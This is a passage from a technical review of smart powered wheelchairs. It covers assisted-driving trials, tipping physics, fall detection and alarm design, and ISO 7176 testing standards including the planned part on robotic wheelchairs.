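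Loke and colleagues noticed that two of their drivers were changing how they drove to make use of the assistance. This could be a sensible adaptation or the beginning of overtrust, and three driving visits are too few to tell which.

Trials with children suggest that assistance doesn't have to erode skill. The 2013 paper describes a British study in which four children with cerebral palsy trained for eight weeks on a chair that could follow a line and stop on contact. Three learned at least three independent driving skills, and the trainers could reduce the help. In another study, all five children needed less assistance after several sessions. But those trainers withdrew the help on purpose, whereas commercial add-ons normally leave it on. A useful experiment, which none of these trials included, would be to switch the assistance off after a year and check whether the driver's unaided driving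 had changed since the start.

### Is the research solving the wrong problem?

Narin, Brian and Smart (2018), in *A Critical Look at Smart Wheelchairs*, ask why almost no full-time wheelchair users had a smart wheelchair after nearly forty years of research. They blame a mismatch between laboratories and daily life. Of 155 papers in an earlier survey, 48 dealt with navigation tasks that did not need to consider a human user.

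They argue that a wheelchair's outline, unlike a robot's, changes as the driver leans out, moves the seat or hangs things on the chair, such as a catheter bag or a respirator. Those objects also block the sensors, and the driver's feet cover one of the sensors' most important views. Keeping farther from obstacles would work in a wide corridor but not in a typical home with narrow doors. Manufacturers give researchers little access to data on seat position or wheel rotation, and insurers often pay only for what is medically necessary. Many drivers with severe disabilities cannot reliably press an emergency stop if the software fails, which leaves the manufacturer with a legal risk that nobody can estimate.

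Narin and colleagues remain optimistic, but they would start with modest aids that leave decisions to the driver, such as backup cameras, and with sensors in the rooms where the driver spends most of the day.

Some of these objections are now weaker. LUCI sells a system that works with several makers' chairs, and it offers researchers a version with access to sensor data and wheel measurements, which Loke and colleagues used to build REACT. Colorado's Medicaid programme paid for Lauren's system, though one approval does not establish a funding policy. The product also follows the objectors' advice in one respect, by leaving the steering to the driver.

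The objection about changing shape has held up well. Lauren's clamp and armrests caused the trouble that Narin and colleagues described, and a person had to visit, measure and adjust. Loke lost a quarter of the participants to a seating problem. An add-on that succeeds in a trial on one standard chair can therefore still fail on the chair a driver needs. The newer trials also haven't dealt with drivers who can't reach a stop button. DFKI's rule that the chair moves only while the driver holds the joystick helps those who can hold it, but not somebody whose hand cramps shut around it.

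### From fewer collisions to fewer injuries

None of these trials was big enough to measure injuries. The 23 drivers in *SWADAPT1* spent about 14 hours on the courses between them. In the cohort of US veterans with spinal cord injury, 14% were injured in a fall each year. Even if all those injuries had happened while driving, and each veteran drove an hour a day, there would have been one injury in about 2,500 hours of driving.

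Collisions on a test course are also a poor measure of serious accidents. The walls in Rennes were flexible plastic, and a contact counted the same whether it would have scraped a hand or broken a foot. On the hardest course, the module cut collisions by two thirds. In the Swedish traffic data, collisions with something other than a motor vehicle made up about 14% of accidents, so the same reduction would prevent about 9% of all accidents. Among the wheelchair users whom Chen interviewed, accidental contact caused 6.8% of accidents, so it would prevent less than 5%. Both estimates assume that the module works as well on streets and in homes as on the course.

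Fewer collisions probably mean fewer scraped hands, bruised shins and damaged doors, and perhaps fewer broken toes. Lauren once broke her toes while a caregiver was driving. Judging whether these systems prevent deaths and head injuries requires evidence about curbs, stairs and traffic, which trials with drivers have hardly tested. LUCI did test curbs, but with its own staff.

Measuring injuries directly would take a much larger trial. If 14% of drivers were injured each year and assistance prevented a quarter of those injuries, researchers would need to follow about 1,400 drivers in each of two groups for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Following drivers for longer, or counting falls instead of injuries, would reduce that number.

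Even a large trial could mislead if it counted only injuries per person, because assistance changes where people go. Two of Loke's drivers chose to try a van ramp that their caregivers normally drive, and both said they would do it only with assistance on. Lauren now drives up and down her own ramp, and Lange believes Lauren meets more drop-offs than before. If assistance halved the risk per kilometre and a driver went twice as far, the number of injuries would stay the same, but the driver would have gained the extra trips.

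## Tip-overs and falls, from prevention to calling for help

Some drivers will still fall even if their chair slows for walls and steps, because its sensors miss an edge or the driver slips during a transfer. How easily a chair tips depends on how far apart its wheels are and how high its center of gravity is. After a fall, a sensor on the chair or on the driver's body can trigger a call for help.

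### How far a chair can lean

A chair standing across a slope stays upright while its centre of mass, the point where its weight effectively acts, is above the ground between its wheels. It tips once that point passes over the lower wheels. If the wheels on each side are b metres from the centre line and the centre of mass is h metres above the ground, the tipping angle θ follows from this formula:

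tan θ = b/h

With wheels 0.56 m apart, b is 0.28 m. If the centre of mass height h is 0.55 m, tan θ is 0.51 and the chair tips at 27°. That height is realistic for an occupied chair. In *The dynamics of electric powered wheelchair sideways tips and falls*, Erickson and colleagues measured the centre of mass of an empty 133 kg chair at 0.449 m above the ground. A 78 kg driver with an assumed centre of mass height of 0.72 m would raise the combined centre of mass to 0.55 m.

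The formula also works lengthwise. The centre of mass of that empty chair was 0.147 m ahead of the rear axle, so without rear anti-tip wheels it would tip backward when facing up a slope of about 18°.

Laboratories use ISO 7176-1, the standard for static stability, to measure the slope angles at which a wheelchair starts to tip. They place the chair on a platform with a dummy in the seat and tilt the platform until the uphill wheels carry no weight. They repeat this with the chair facing uphill, downhill and sideways, in its most and least stable settings. The results apply to a chair standing still on an even slope.

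Turning reduces the margin. At speed v on a curve of radius R, the chair accelerates sideways at v²/R. On level ground, if the tyres grip, it tips when this acceleration exceeds g·b/h, which is 5.0 m/s² for the example chair. At 10 km/h, any turn with a radius under 1.5 m would tip it.

### Why a 15 cm curb can tip the chair

A 15 cm curb tilts the example chair 15.5°, much less than 27°, when the wheels on one side are on the road and the others are on the pavement. The sine of the tilt is 0.15/0.56. If helpers lowered the chair gently into that position, it would stay there.

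A chair that drops into the same position is still rotating when it gets there. In a rigid model, its centre of mass falls about 9.5 cm, from 0.70 m above the road to 0.605 m when the lower wheels land. The chair tips if its centre of mass then passes over the lower wheels, where its height is √(0.28² + 0.55²) = 0.617 m. That is only 1.2 cm higher, so about an eighth of the energy from the drop is enough to tip the chair.

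The landing absorbs part of that energy, because the chair stops turning about its upper wheels and starts turning about its lower ones. If the wheels land without bouncing, a rigid chair of these dimensions still keeps at least a third of the energy, enough to lift the centre of mass by about 3.3 cm. Real tyres, suspension and skidding wheels absorb more, so many chairs will stay upright after the drop, but a tipping angle of 27° on the data sheet does not guarantee it.

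Raising the seat or leaning reduces all these margins. The table assumes a 150 kg chair and an 80 kg driver. Raising the seat by 30 cm lifts the driver and 20 kg of seat, which raises the combined centre of mass from 0.55 m to 0.68 m. Leaning moves the driver's centre of mass 10 cm toward the side on which the chair would tip.

| Seat and driver | Tipping angle on a side slope | Tightest turn at 10 km/h | Further rise that tips the chair on a 15 cm curb |
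|---|---|---|---|
| Seat low, driver upright | 27° | 1.5 m | 1.2 cm |
| Seat low, driver leaning | 24° | 1.8 m | 0.7 cm |
| Seat raised, driver upright | 22° | 1.9 m | 0.5 cm |
| Seat raised, driver leaning | 20° | 2.2 m | 0.2 cm |

This is why makers limit a chair's speed while the seat is up. The recalled Permobil M3 lacked this protection. The speed limit doesn't help much at a curb, where the energy comes from the drop, so a chair with drop-off sensing should also keep farther from edges when the seat is raised.

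### Crash tests with a dummy

Erickson and colleagues put a 78 kg crash-test dummy in their rear-wheel-drive chair and used a remote joystick to drive the chair off a platform 0.30 to 0.41 m high. The chair went over the edge at 0.6 to 1.5 m/s, at angles from nearly parallel to nearly perpendicular to the edge. Of the eight runs with the dummy, they excluded two that the remote driver had steered badly and two near-duplicates. They used the other four to check a computer simulation, which reproduced the outcome of each.

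They then simulated 54 cases, combining three speeds up to 1.34 m/s (4.8 km/h), three curb heights (0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 m) and three approach angles, each with and without a lap belt. Speed made no significant difference to whether the chair tipped. The approach angle mattered most. With a belted dummy, the chair tipped at all nine combinations of speed and curb height when it crossed the edge at 25°, nearly parallel to it, but at only one of the nine when it crossed at 60°.

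A chair that approaches a drop-off at a shallow angle drops both wheels on one side and rolls across its narrow width, whereas one that approaches squarely drops both front wheels and pitches along its greater length. The edge is also harder to detect in time on a shallow approach. At 25°, a sensor on the centre line aimed 1 m ahead of the wheels would detect the edge when the nearer wheel had only about 0.4 m left to travel, so each side of the chair needs its own sensor.

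Approaching a curb squarely has a different danger: the user can fall out while the chair stays upright. Without a belt, the dummy fell forward out of the chair in most 60° runs at the two higher curbs. At the 0.2 m curb, it stayed in its seat at that angle with or without a belt.

The team estimated head injury with the Head Injury Criterion, which is the head's average acceleration in g, raised to the power 2.5 and multiplied by the duration in seconds, for the worst stretch of up to 15 ms. A score of 1,000 corresponds to 85 g for 15 ms, and above that level more than 16% of people would suffer a life-threatening injury. The average score was 610 without a belt and 29 with one, or about 70 g and 21 g over 15 ms. Five unbelted runs scored above 1,000, and no belted run reached 200.

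The dummy cannot put out an arm to break its fall, but many drivers can't either, and in many of the simulated falls it hit the ground within 0.51 s, about the time a healthy person needs to react. The height of the curbs is a bigger weakness, because even the lowest was 5 cm higher than a standard curb. The results therefore show which approach is worst, but not how often a chair would tip at an ordinary curb. They also don't cover chairs driving at 10 km/h.

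### Belts, padding and slope warnings

A lap belt was the most effective protection in these simulations. It also makes padding practical, because the heads of belted dummies in tipping chairs landed within a few centimetres of the same point beside the chair, where a padded side support on the headrest might cushion them. Drivers who fell from an upright chair landed anywhere from 1.4 m behind it to 2.1 m in front, out of reach of any pad on the chair.

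But belts have serious drawbacks. A driver can slide under a loose belt and suffocate, and a tight one can cause pressure sores. If the driver can't open the buckle, the belt is legally and ethically a restraint. After a tip-over, that driver also hangs from the belt in a chair on its side until somebody arrives, so a belt makes a working alarm more important.

A chair can warn its driver that a slope is getting too steep. An accelerometer measures gravity together with the chair's own acceleration. Its reading gives the tilt when the chair is stationary, but braking at 1.5 m/s² on a level floor registers as a 9° slope. A gyroscope measures rotation and is unaffected by braking, but its small errors add up over minutes. Software commonly combines the two many times a second, for example by adding 98% of the angle calculated from the gyroscope to 2% of the angle from the accelerometer.

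Chandra and colleagues used the accelerometer alone, and its readings were too noisy once the chassis moved. When the chassis was stationary on a slope, the readings had a standard deviation of at most 2.4°. When it drove, the standard deviation was 11° in pitch on flat ground and 62° in roll on rough ground. If the flat-ground pitch readings followed a bell curve, about one in eight would have exceeded 20°. A full-size chair vibrates less than their small chassis, but a warning based on raw readings would still sound constantly on cobbles.

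The tilt angle that triggers a warning should depend on the chair. For a chair that tips at 27°, a warning at 10° leaves a margin for a bump or a turn, and the threshold should be lower when the seat is raised. The warning helps on a slope that steepens gradually, but it comes too late at a curb. *Development of a New Negative Obstacle Sensor for Augmented Electric Wheelchair* notes that the tip there begins when a wheel leaves the edge. *IoT Wheelchair Control System Based on Multi-Mode Sensing and Human-Machine Interaction* describes a design that sends the chair's tilt angles to a remote guardian, who can send help but can't prevent a tip that is over within a second or so.

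### Why a tip-over is easier to detect than a fall from the chair

A chair that has tipped over usually stays down, so the software can wait a few seconds to confirm the accident. If the chair has leaned more than 45° for two seconds, it has almost certainly tipped, because nobody drives on a slope that steep and a chair that tips at 27° could not recover from such a lean. A loose wire on Chandra's prototype interrupted the inertial sensor's readings for 2.06 s. That gap could have hidden the impact of a tip-over, but the chair would still have been tilted when the readings resumed.

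A tip-over detector can be very simple. *Radio Frequency Identification (RFID) in health care* describes one under the seat, made of a tilt switch between two small antennas. When the chair rolls over, the switch connects a radio chip, which is powered by a nearby reader's signal and sends back a code. It works only within range of a reader, so it would suit a care home better than a street.

When the driver falls out and the chair stays upright, the chair has no lasting tilt to measure, so the software must look for a jolt, an empty seat or the movement of the driver's body. Software that uses a body-worn accelerometer usually looks for a near-zero reading as the person drops, then a spike at impact, and often a period of stillness. In *Advancing Assistive Robotics*, Hossain and Hoque (2026) describe a prototype wheelchair with several control modes that detects falls from the near-zero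 reading and the spike. They tested the chair's controls and health sensors with 20 patients but did not report how many falls the detector caught or how many false alarms it gave.

Falls from a wheelchair fit this pattern badly. If a driver's centre of mass drops from 0.72 m to 0.15 m, the fall releases about a third less energy than a fall from standing, which might start at 1.0 m. A driver who slides off the cushion never comes close to free fall, because the seat and footrests carry part of the weight. Stillness is also weak evidence of a fall if the driver can't move their arms.

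A switch in the seat can detect when the seat is empty. Sarkar, Roy and Maniruzzaman (2025), in *Brain Controlled Wheelchair with Smart Feature*, fitted one to a miniature chair, and it sent a text message in all three tests. But the seat also empties at every transfer. A driver who leaves the chair eight times a day would empty the seat 2,920 times a year, and perhaps two of those would be falls. The signal becomes useful when combined with data on the chair's movement. If the seat empties while the wheels are turning, or just after a hard stop, the driver has probably fallen. Distinguishing a fall during a transfer from a normal transfer requires a sensor on the driver.

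| Sensor | Chair tips over | Driver falls, chair stays upright | Ordinary events that look the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inertial sensor on the chair | Detects the lasting tilt | Detects a jolt at most | Chair lying on its side for repair or transport |
| Switch or pressure mat in the seat | Misses it if a belt holds the driver against the seat | Detects the empty seat | Every transfer |
| Sensor on the wrist or chest | Detects it if trained on wheelchair falls | Detects it if trained on wheelchair falls | Sharp arm movements, dropping onto a bed |
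| Camera in the room | Detects it if the view is clear | Detects it if the view is clear | Exercising or lying down on the floor |

The videos used to train fall-detection cameras have rarely included wheelchair users. *SAFER-Activities* (2026), a collection of labelled videos of falls and everyday activities, was made partly to fill this gap. It has a subset with wheelchairs and a test set recorded in a home. A camera on the wall still covers only one room, and many falls happen in the bathroom, where few people want a camera.

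### What studies of wheelchair falls found

Most fall detectors on the market are designed for people who walk. In *Development of an automated fall detection device specific to wheelchair users*, an Apple Watch's built-in detector caught only 4.7% of staged falls from a wheelchair. The watch was a 2019 model, and the volunteers were young, able-bodied and landed on a crash pad, which softens the impact. A newer watch might do better in falls onto a hard floor, but it would need to detect far more falls to be useful.

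The same paper describes an algorithm designed specifically to detect wheelchair falls. Thirty people wore accelerometers on the wrist, chest and head. They performed daily activities such as transfers, then fell from a manual wheelchair onto a pad three times in each of four directions. The researchers cut the recordings into four-second windows, calculated 38 features for each and trained the algorithm to distinguish falls from other activities. It classified 99.6% of the windows correctly with the wrist sensor and 99.5% with the chest sensor.

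That result does not give the false alarm rate in daily life. A device worn for 16 hours a day records 14,400 four-second windows. If the program misjudged 0.4% of them, it would raise 58 false alarms a day. The real number should be much lower, because most windows contain hardly any movement, but measuring it would take long recordings from ordinary life. The researchers also centred each test window on the event, but in daily use the time of a fall isn't known in advance. They also used a manual wheelchair, and a powered one vibrates and weighs far more.

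Researchers have few recordings of real falls because falls are rare and unpredictable. Palmerini, Klenk and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning*, analysed 143 real falls, which they called the largest collection to date. *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* reports a smaller test in daily life that did not focus on wheelchair users. Nineteen older and five young adults wore accelerometers for about 400 hours in total. The older adults had ten unplanned falls, and the system detected eight. With so few falls, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

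The young adults had no false alarms in 28.5 hours, but a system that averages one every 20 hours, or more than one a day, would also have none in about a quarter of trials that long.

The group behind the wheelchair algorithm has since developed it into WheelSafe, a system that runs on a smartwatch and phone. Rice, Peeler and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of a Fall Detection System for Older Adults*, report more than 99% accuracy and feedback from 20 older adults, 4 care partners and 10 clinicians and researchers, but don't give a daily false alarm rate. TechSAge's *D2. WheelSafe* describes a study, now recruiting, in which wheelchair and scooter users will wear the device for 12 weeks and log their falls. The field needs this test, but it will have to be fairly large. At two falls a year each, 50 participants would have about 23 falls in 12 weeks. Even if the device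 detected all of them, its true miss rate could be as high as 12%.

### Why most alarms would be false

If a driver falls twice a year, and a detector catches 95% of the falls but gives one false alarm a month, it raises an average of 1.9 real alarms and 12 false ones a year. About one alarm in seven is real.

Improving the detection rate would barely raise the share of alarms that are real. Even a perfect detector with the same false alarm rate would give 2 real alarms out of 14. For half of the alarms to be real, false alarms would have to fall to about two a year.

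Two falls a year is a fairly high rate. *The Usability of a Smartphone-Based Fall Risk Assessment App* reports that roughly 75% of wheelchair users fall at least once a year, but the American veterans with spinal cord injury averaged only 0.84 falls each. At that rate, about one alarm in 16 would be real. In a care home with 40 such detectors, staff would answer 480 false alarms and about 32 real ones a year, and they would be unlikely to hurry to every one.

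Letting the driver cancel alarms helps more than improving the algorithm. If drivers cancel nine out of ten false alarms, only 1.2 a year reach anyone else. For a driver who falls twice a year, 3.1 alarms then go out annually, and six in ten are real. The older adults whom Rice and colleagues consulted asked for a cancel function, but it helps only if the driver can use it.

### How long a driver can wait

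Rice and colleagues report that people spend an average of 9 minutes on the floor after a fall from a wheelchair or scooter, with a range of 1 to 45 minutes, and that 80% need help to get up. *Insights on an automated fall detection device* also reports that waits of ten minutes or more are common. An alarm that brings help in ten minutes would therefore do little in the average fall, when someone is probably already nearby. It would mainly help people who would otherwise be on the floor for 45 minutes or all night.

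Lying on the floor after a fall does harm even without an injury. *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* lists muscle damage, dehydration, anxiety and fear of falling as effects. Long waits for help are also associated with later injuries from falls, admission to long-term care and death. Part of that association must come from frailer people lying longer, so faster help would not remove all of it. Some powered-chair drivers are in more immediate danger. Someone without feeling in their legs can develop a pressure sore without noticing, and someone whose ventilator tube has come off has minutes at most to get help.

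Fear of falling and not being found can also keep people at home. *Designing for the Intersection of Aging and Disability* illustrates this with an invented manual wheelchair user, a man of 66 with painful shoulders who can no longer lift himself back into his chair. He stays indoors because he is afraid of being stranded, and starts going out again once he has a fall detector. Many real people plausibly stay home for the same reason.

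### From the fall to the phone call

After a tip-over, the driver's body or the ground may press on the joystick and keep the wheels turning next to the driver's hands and clothes. The chair should therefore cut the motors as soon as it has tipped too far to recover. If the driver falls from an upright chair, stopping is more urgent because the chair could run them over. An empty-seat signal can trigger that stop, but a bump may also trigger it by lifting the driver off the switch for a moment. If the chair waits half a second to confirm that the seat is empty, it travels 0.83 m at 6 km/h. The electronics that send the alarm should stay on and have their own small battery in case the crash breaks a cable.

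The chair also needs a way to release an automatic stop. Hossain and Hoque's published program stops the chair after a fall, a health alert or an obstacle, and according to a comment in the program, the stop lasts until the hazard clears. But no line of code releases the stop, so a single false alarm would immobilise the chair until somebody restarted it. The program also treats a heart rate above 140 as a heart attack, so a fright might immobilise the chair too.

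A countdown follows, during which the driver can cancel the alarm. The most important decision is what happens if the driver does nothing. According to *Designing for the Intersection of Aging and Disability*, WheelSafe sends a text message to a care partner when the user indicates that help is needed, so an unconscious user would apparently get no help. By contrast, if an Apple Watch detects a hard fall and then about a minute without movement, it starts a 30-second countdown with tapping and an increasingly loud sound, then calls emergency services automatically.

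If the Apple Watch detects movement, however, it waits for an answer and does not call. A driver who has involuntary movements, or who is awake and struggling but can't reach the watch with the other hand, could wait indefinitely for help. If a driver stays still but can't tap "Cancel", every false alarm ends in an emergency call. This driver needs to be able to cancel with the head switch or sip-and-puff tube they use for driving. The chair could also cancel the alarm automatically when it is upright, the seat is occupied and the driver starts driving again.

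The chair then has to get the alarm to someone who can help. In the design by Sarkar and colleagues, the chair sends a Bluetooth signal to the driver's phone, and the phone sends the text. That fails if the phone is charging in another room or has a flat battery. A watch or chair with its own mobile connection doesn't need the phone but may have no signal in a lift or a basement. Some newer Apple devices also have a satellite link, which needs a clear view of the sky. If no message gets through, the chair should sound a loud alarm and keep trying to send it. The watchdog idea can also be applied to the phone connection. If the chair sends a short signal to a monitoring service every day, the service can detect a dead link before the driver needs it.

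The message needs a location. Apple's watch sends the emergency services its latitude and longitude, which is good enough in a park. In a block of flats, the crew can't tell from coordinates which floor to go to, so the message should include the home address, the flat number and how to get in. It should also say that the driver may be unable to speak. One neighbour can't lift a 150 kg chair, so the message should give the chair's weight and say that it may be lying on the driver.

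A delivered message may still go unread. *An AI-IoT Based Smart Wheelchair* (Islam, Hasib and colleagues, 2026) describes an alert design to avoid. The chair has no fall detection, but it sends an email when the driver's temperature reaches 100°F. The program marks the email as sent as soon as it starts sending it, and sends no other until the temperature drops below 100°F, even if the first email fails or nobody opens it.

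An alarm system should instead ask each recipient to confirm, and move on to the next one if they don't. It could text and ring the first contact, try a second contact after two minutes, and call a staffed monitoring centre two minutes later. With a 30-second countdown, a trained person would know about the fall in less than five minutes. A direct emergency call is faster, but it can fail too. Apple warns that its watch can't select an option if the local emergency line answers with a menu such as "Press 1".

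The contact's response is the weak point in this example, which uses invented but plausible figures. Suppose the chair detects 95% of falls, the phone or radio works 95% of the time, the network is available 95% of the time, and a single contact responds within ten minutes 60% of the time. Help is then on its way in 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.60, or 51% of falls. Perfect detection would raise that to 54%. Adding two more contacts, each independently responding 60% of the time, would raise it to 80%. But real contacts may all be asleep at the same time, which is a good reason to have a staffed centre as the last contact.

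### Who gets to know

Fall alarms collect information that drivers may not want to share. The remote guardian in the *IoT Wheelchair Control System* receives the chair's posture continuously, and the chair built by Islam and colleagues uploads heart rate, temperature and other readings to a cloud service every ten seconds. An alarm doesn't require either transmission, because the chair can process its sensor data on board and send a location only if the driver doesn't cancel the alarm after a fall.

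The older adults in the WheelSafe interviews wanted to change who is contacted. An adult may prefer a friend to a parent, or want one contact by day and another at night. The record of past falls is even more sensitive. A clinician can use it to improve the seating or the transfer technique, but a care home or insurer could use it to argue that the driver should no longer have a powered chair. If drivers expect that, they will switch the detector off. So the driver should decide who can see the record, and be able to have an alarm sent without the fall being recorded.

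### Testing the whole chain

To show with 95% confidence that a detector catches at least 95% of falls, testers need it to catch 59 falls in a row. The falls should include a tip to each side, a slide off the cushion, a fall during a transfer and a fall with the belt on, because a detector can catch 59 identical sideways tips and still miss every slide. A dummy can replace a person for dangerous falls onto a hard floor. Somebody who doesn't know what the device reported should judge each fall from a recording. In *Effectiveness of a Smartwatch App in Detecting Induced Falls* (Brew, Faux and Blanchard, 2022), 22 healthy adults staged falls and near falls, and a blinded assessor compared them with video.

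A fall detector's false alarm rate can be measured without any falls. Three months of ordinary use without a false alarm would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one a month. Ten drivers could together provide that much use in nine days, but those days might not include a van journey, a wheelchair repair or a wheelchair dance class. A longer trial with drivers who have spasms or tremor would be more convincing.

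The rest of the chain needs separate tests. Testers can lay the chair on its side in a basement, leave the phone in another room, disconnect the main battery and choose a contact who has silenced their phone for the night. They should measure the time until a person confirms that they are coming, because a message marked "sent" does not mean that help is on the way. They should also put the driver on the floor, safely and with help at hand, and check whether the driver can reach the cancel button. After installation, a monthly drill with the real contacts would catch a changed phone number or an expired mobile contract.

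## Testing the chair, and the standards for it

A monthly drill can show whether a fall alarm reaches a neighbour. The rest of the chair needs laboratory testing, which usually follows ISO 7176, an international series of wheelchair standards. No published part of the series covers automated driving, so the maker of a smart wheelchair must devise its own tests for whether the chair detects a glass door or the top of a staircase.

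### What the series covers

Each part of the ISO wheelchair standard covers one property of the chair. Some parts set limits, and others only describe how to measure the property. ISO (2017) leaves the requirements for stability in motion to other documents. In Europe, many of the limits are in EN 12184, and BSI, the British standards body, lists a proposed revision of it.

| Part | What the laboratory does | What a smart wheelchair's maker still doesn't learn |
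|---|---|---|
| 1, static stability | Tilts a stationary chair until it starts to tip | Whether the chair keeps away from edges |
| 2, dynamic stability | Starts, brakes, turns and crosses steps | Whether the chair would have detected the step |
| 3, brakes | Measures the stopping distance after a command | How long the sensors take to give that command |
| 10, obstacle climbing | Drives the chair up and down ever higher steps | Whether the chair can tell a safe step from a dangerous one |
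| 14, power and control | Breaks and short-circuits wires | What happens when an obstacle sensor fails |
| 21, electromagnetic compatibility | Exposes the chair to radio waves and static | Whether interference blinds a sensor |

Parts 2, 10 and 14 apply only to chairs that carry one person at no more than 15 km/h.

### Breaking wires on a slope

ISO amended the current edition of Part 14 (ISO, 2022) in 2025, but only to correct a reference to another standard. The edition's single-fault tests cover errors in the joystick signal, failures in the part of the controller that feeds the motors, and loss of power. The withdrawn 2008 edition has the same three groups of tests and shows how they work, though the limits may have changed since.

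For the joystick signal, ISO (2008) gives these steps:

1. The tester studies the circuit diagram and marks every wire that carries power to the joystick or signals from it.
2. The tester fits a switch into one of those wires, so that opening the switch imitates a break.
3. The tester drives the chair down a slope at half its top speed, opens the switch at a mark on the ground and measures how far the chair goes before it stops.
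4. The tester repeats the run, this time also moving the joystick to its stop position at the mark.
5. After doing this for every marked wire, the tester connects wires in pairs to imitate short circuits.

A cable with eight marked wires has eight possible breaks and up to 28 pairs of wires, so testing them could take 72 runs. ISO warns that the chair may start moving at full speed, out of control.

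To pass, the chair must stop after a fault without tipping over, within five times its normal stopping distance from the same speed on the same slope. The Q700 M HD, the chair in TÜV SÜD's brake tests, stopped from 8 km/h in 1.51 m on a 6° descent. From half that speed it would need about 0.38 m, so it could roll 1.9 m after a fault and still pass. That is a reasonable allowance on an open ramp, but if a wire broke 1 m from a staircase, the chair would have only about half that distance to stop.

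Liquids can also corrupt the signal, and ISO lists rainwater and urine among the causes of faults observed in wheelchairs. With the drive wheels raised off the ground, the tester joins two wires through a resistor and gradually lowers the resistance to imitate a damp connector. The wheels must not turn faster than 0.1 m/s, and no part that touches the driver may move more than 10 mm. This test comes closest to checking for a drifting joystick.

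The tests run on a slope because changes in the chair's behaviour after a fault are easier to notice there. On level ground, friction can stop a chair whose motors no longer brake, but on a ramp the chair keeps rolling. The slope is not meant to find the steepest gradient the chair can handle. ISO uses 6° by default, and 3° for chairs meant mainly for indoor use or too weak to climb 6° at more than 0.5 km/h. It also limits the room temperature so that testers can compare the chair with and without the fault. The tests could therefore miss a fault that appears only in frost.

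Part 14 also has a test of whether the chair can stop when it loses power, for instance because a battery lead has come loose. Slopes matter here too, since only the brakes can hold the chair when the motors have no power. Separate clauses cover switching off while driving, driving on a nearly flat battery, and switching the chair on when the joystick is already off-centre.

These tests barely cover obstacle sensing. ISO defines a control device as what the operator uses to indicate speed and direction, so the wires to be broken are the joystick's, and an obstacle sensor's cable probably doesn't count. In 2008 ISO also required makers to reduce the danger from any single fault and to tell the testers how they had done so. That requirement covers a sensor in principle, but a chair that kept driving after its obstacle sensor failed could still pass every wire test.

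### Software, add-ons and radio links

ISO left software testing out of the 2008 edition of its standard as impracticable. The 2022 edition has a clause on software faults that sets requirements but gives no test method. ISO now also refers to IEC 62304, a standard for how companies develop and maintain medical software. Evidence about the software is therefore likely to consist largely of the maker's own records.

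Records can't replace a test of the finished chair. The recalled Permobil M3 could drive too fast with its seat raised more than 50 mm, and a tester could have found this in a minute by raising the seat and pushing the joystick forward. To find such faults, testers need to list every condition that should limit the chair's speed and drive the chair under each one.

A short clause covers use in combination with other devices, but it too has no test method of its own. This matters for sensor kits such as LUCI's, which send commands to a chair made by another company. A laboratory could test the chair alone, find nothing wrong, and never test it with the kit.

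The 2022 edition adds a wireless clause that covers labelling, a risk assessment and coexistence testing, which checks that radio devices can work near each other without harmful interference. Coexistence testing would not find the flaw that let security researchers take over a WHILL chair, because the chair's Bluetooth link worked properly but accepted commands from strangers. Another new clause covers protection against unauthorized access. That clause follows a test of how well the electronics' cases withstand abuse, which suggests that ISO was thinking of people opening the case at least as much as of hackers.

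### Radio waves and static

ISO (2025) updated Part 21 because people now use phones and other radio equipment much closer to wheelchairs. The tester places the chair on an insulating stand with its drive wheels free to turn and exposes it to a radio field of 20 volts per metre, at frequencies from 26 MHz to 2.7 GHz. A 5-watt handheld radio produces roughly this field at a distance of 0.8 m. Further tests imitate transmitters close to the chair. The tester also applies static discharges of up to 8,000 volts by direct contact and 15,000 volts through the air, and exposes the chair to the magnetic field of mains electricity.

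The average wheel speed may change by no more than 20%. On a chair that steers by driving its two wheels at different speeds, the difference between those speeds may change by no more than 25%. Motors for the seat or legrests must not start by themselves if that could affect the driver's safety. The same rules apply to manual chairs with an add-on motor, although Part 2 excludes those chairs.

A 20% change in speed is a large tolerance for a chair that calculates its own stopping distance. If interference raised the speed from 6 to 7.2 km/h, the chair in the earlier worked example would need 1.9 m to stop instead of 1.4 m. A chair that measures its wheel speed could allow for the difference, but one that relies on the commanded speed would brake too late.

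After each static discharge, the tester watches the chair for 2 seconds. ISO considers an indefinite wait impractical and assumes that any failure will occur in that time. This is sensible for a motor controller, because a fault immediately affects the wheels. But if a discharge crashed the computer that reads the cameras, the wheels might keep turning at the right speed without obstacle sensing. The wheels of a smart chair might also fail to turn in a small test chamber because the walls are too close. If the tester switches off the sensing to make them turn, the test does not assess the sensors.

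### Steps and sudden turns

Part 2 has 14 driving tests, counting each direction the chair could tip separately. The tester brakes on the level and on slopes, turns suddenly at full speed, drives off a slope onto flat ground, and crosses steps forward and backward. Each test starts slowly and gets faster until the chair scores 0, the worst result, or reaches its top speed. The tester sets any adjustable anti-tip wheels to their least effective position. Since the 2017 edition, a remote control can replace the person in the seat, which makes the riskier tests much safer.

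In one test, the chair drives down a step at an oblique angle, the approach that most often tipped the chair in Erickson's simulations. The standard steps are only 15, 25 and 50 mm high, and the tester uses higher ones only if the maker claims the chair can handle them. A 50 mm step tilts a chair with wheels 0.56 m apart by 5°, compared with 15.5° for a 150 mm curb, so a chair that does well in Part 2 could still tip over at a missed curb. The tests also leave out accessories, such as a ventilator or a heavy bag on the backrest, which can shift the centre of mass.

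Part 10 measures how high a step a chair can climb and descend. ISO (2008) specifies an obstacle that the tester can raise 5 mm at a time, up to 200 mm. The maker publishes the results, which are useful for programming drop-off sensing. If a chair can safely descend 60 mm, the software can allow drops up to somewhat less than that and block anything deeper. The tester aims for the step deliberately, so the result doesn't show whether the chair would detect a step that the driver had missed.

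ISO reviewed Part 2 in 2023 and confirmed it without changes, and ISO did the same with Part 10.

### The parts in preparation

Part 34, on robotic wheelchairs, is meant to fill the gap. A vote on the proposal opened in January 2026, and ISO (2026) registered the project on 5 May. ISO reports that a working group has prepared a draft and that the project is still at stage 20.00, the first after approval. A committee draft, a public enquiry and a final vote normally follow, so publication before 2028 would be quick. The title also contains a second number, 7176-44, which looks like a leftover from earlier numbering.

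The draft covers automated driving functions that sense, plan and act without human intervention in the driving. It is meant to include a classification of levels and a test method for the functions. ISO says its purpose is to check that the chair's driving, including its software, poses no unacceptable risks, and that the draft will complement Part 14. The same working group is responsible for the draft and the Part 14 amendment (ISO, 2026), which should help keep the two consistent.

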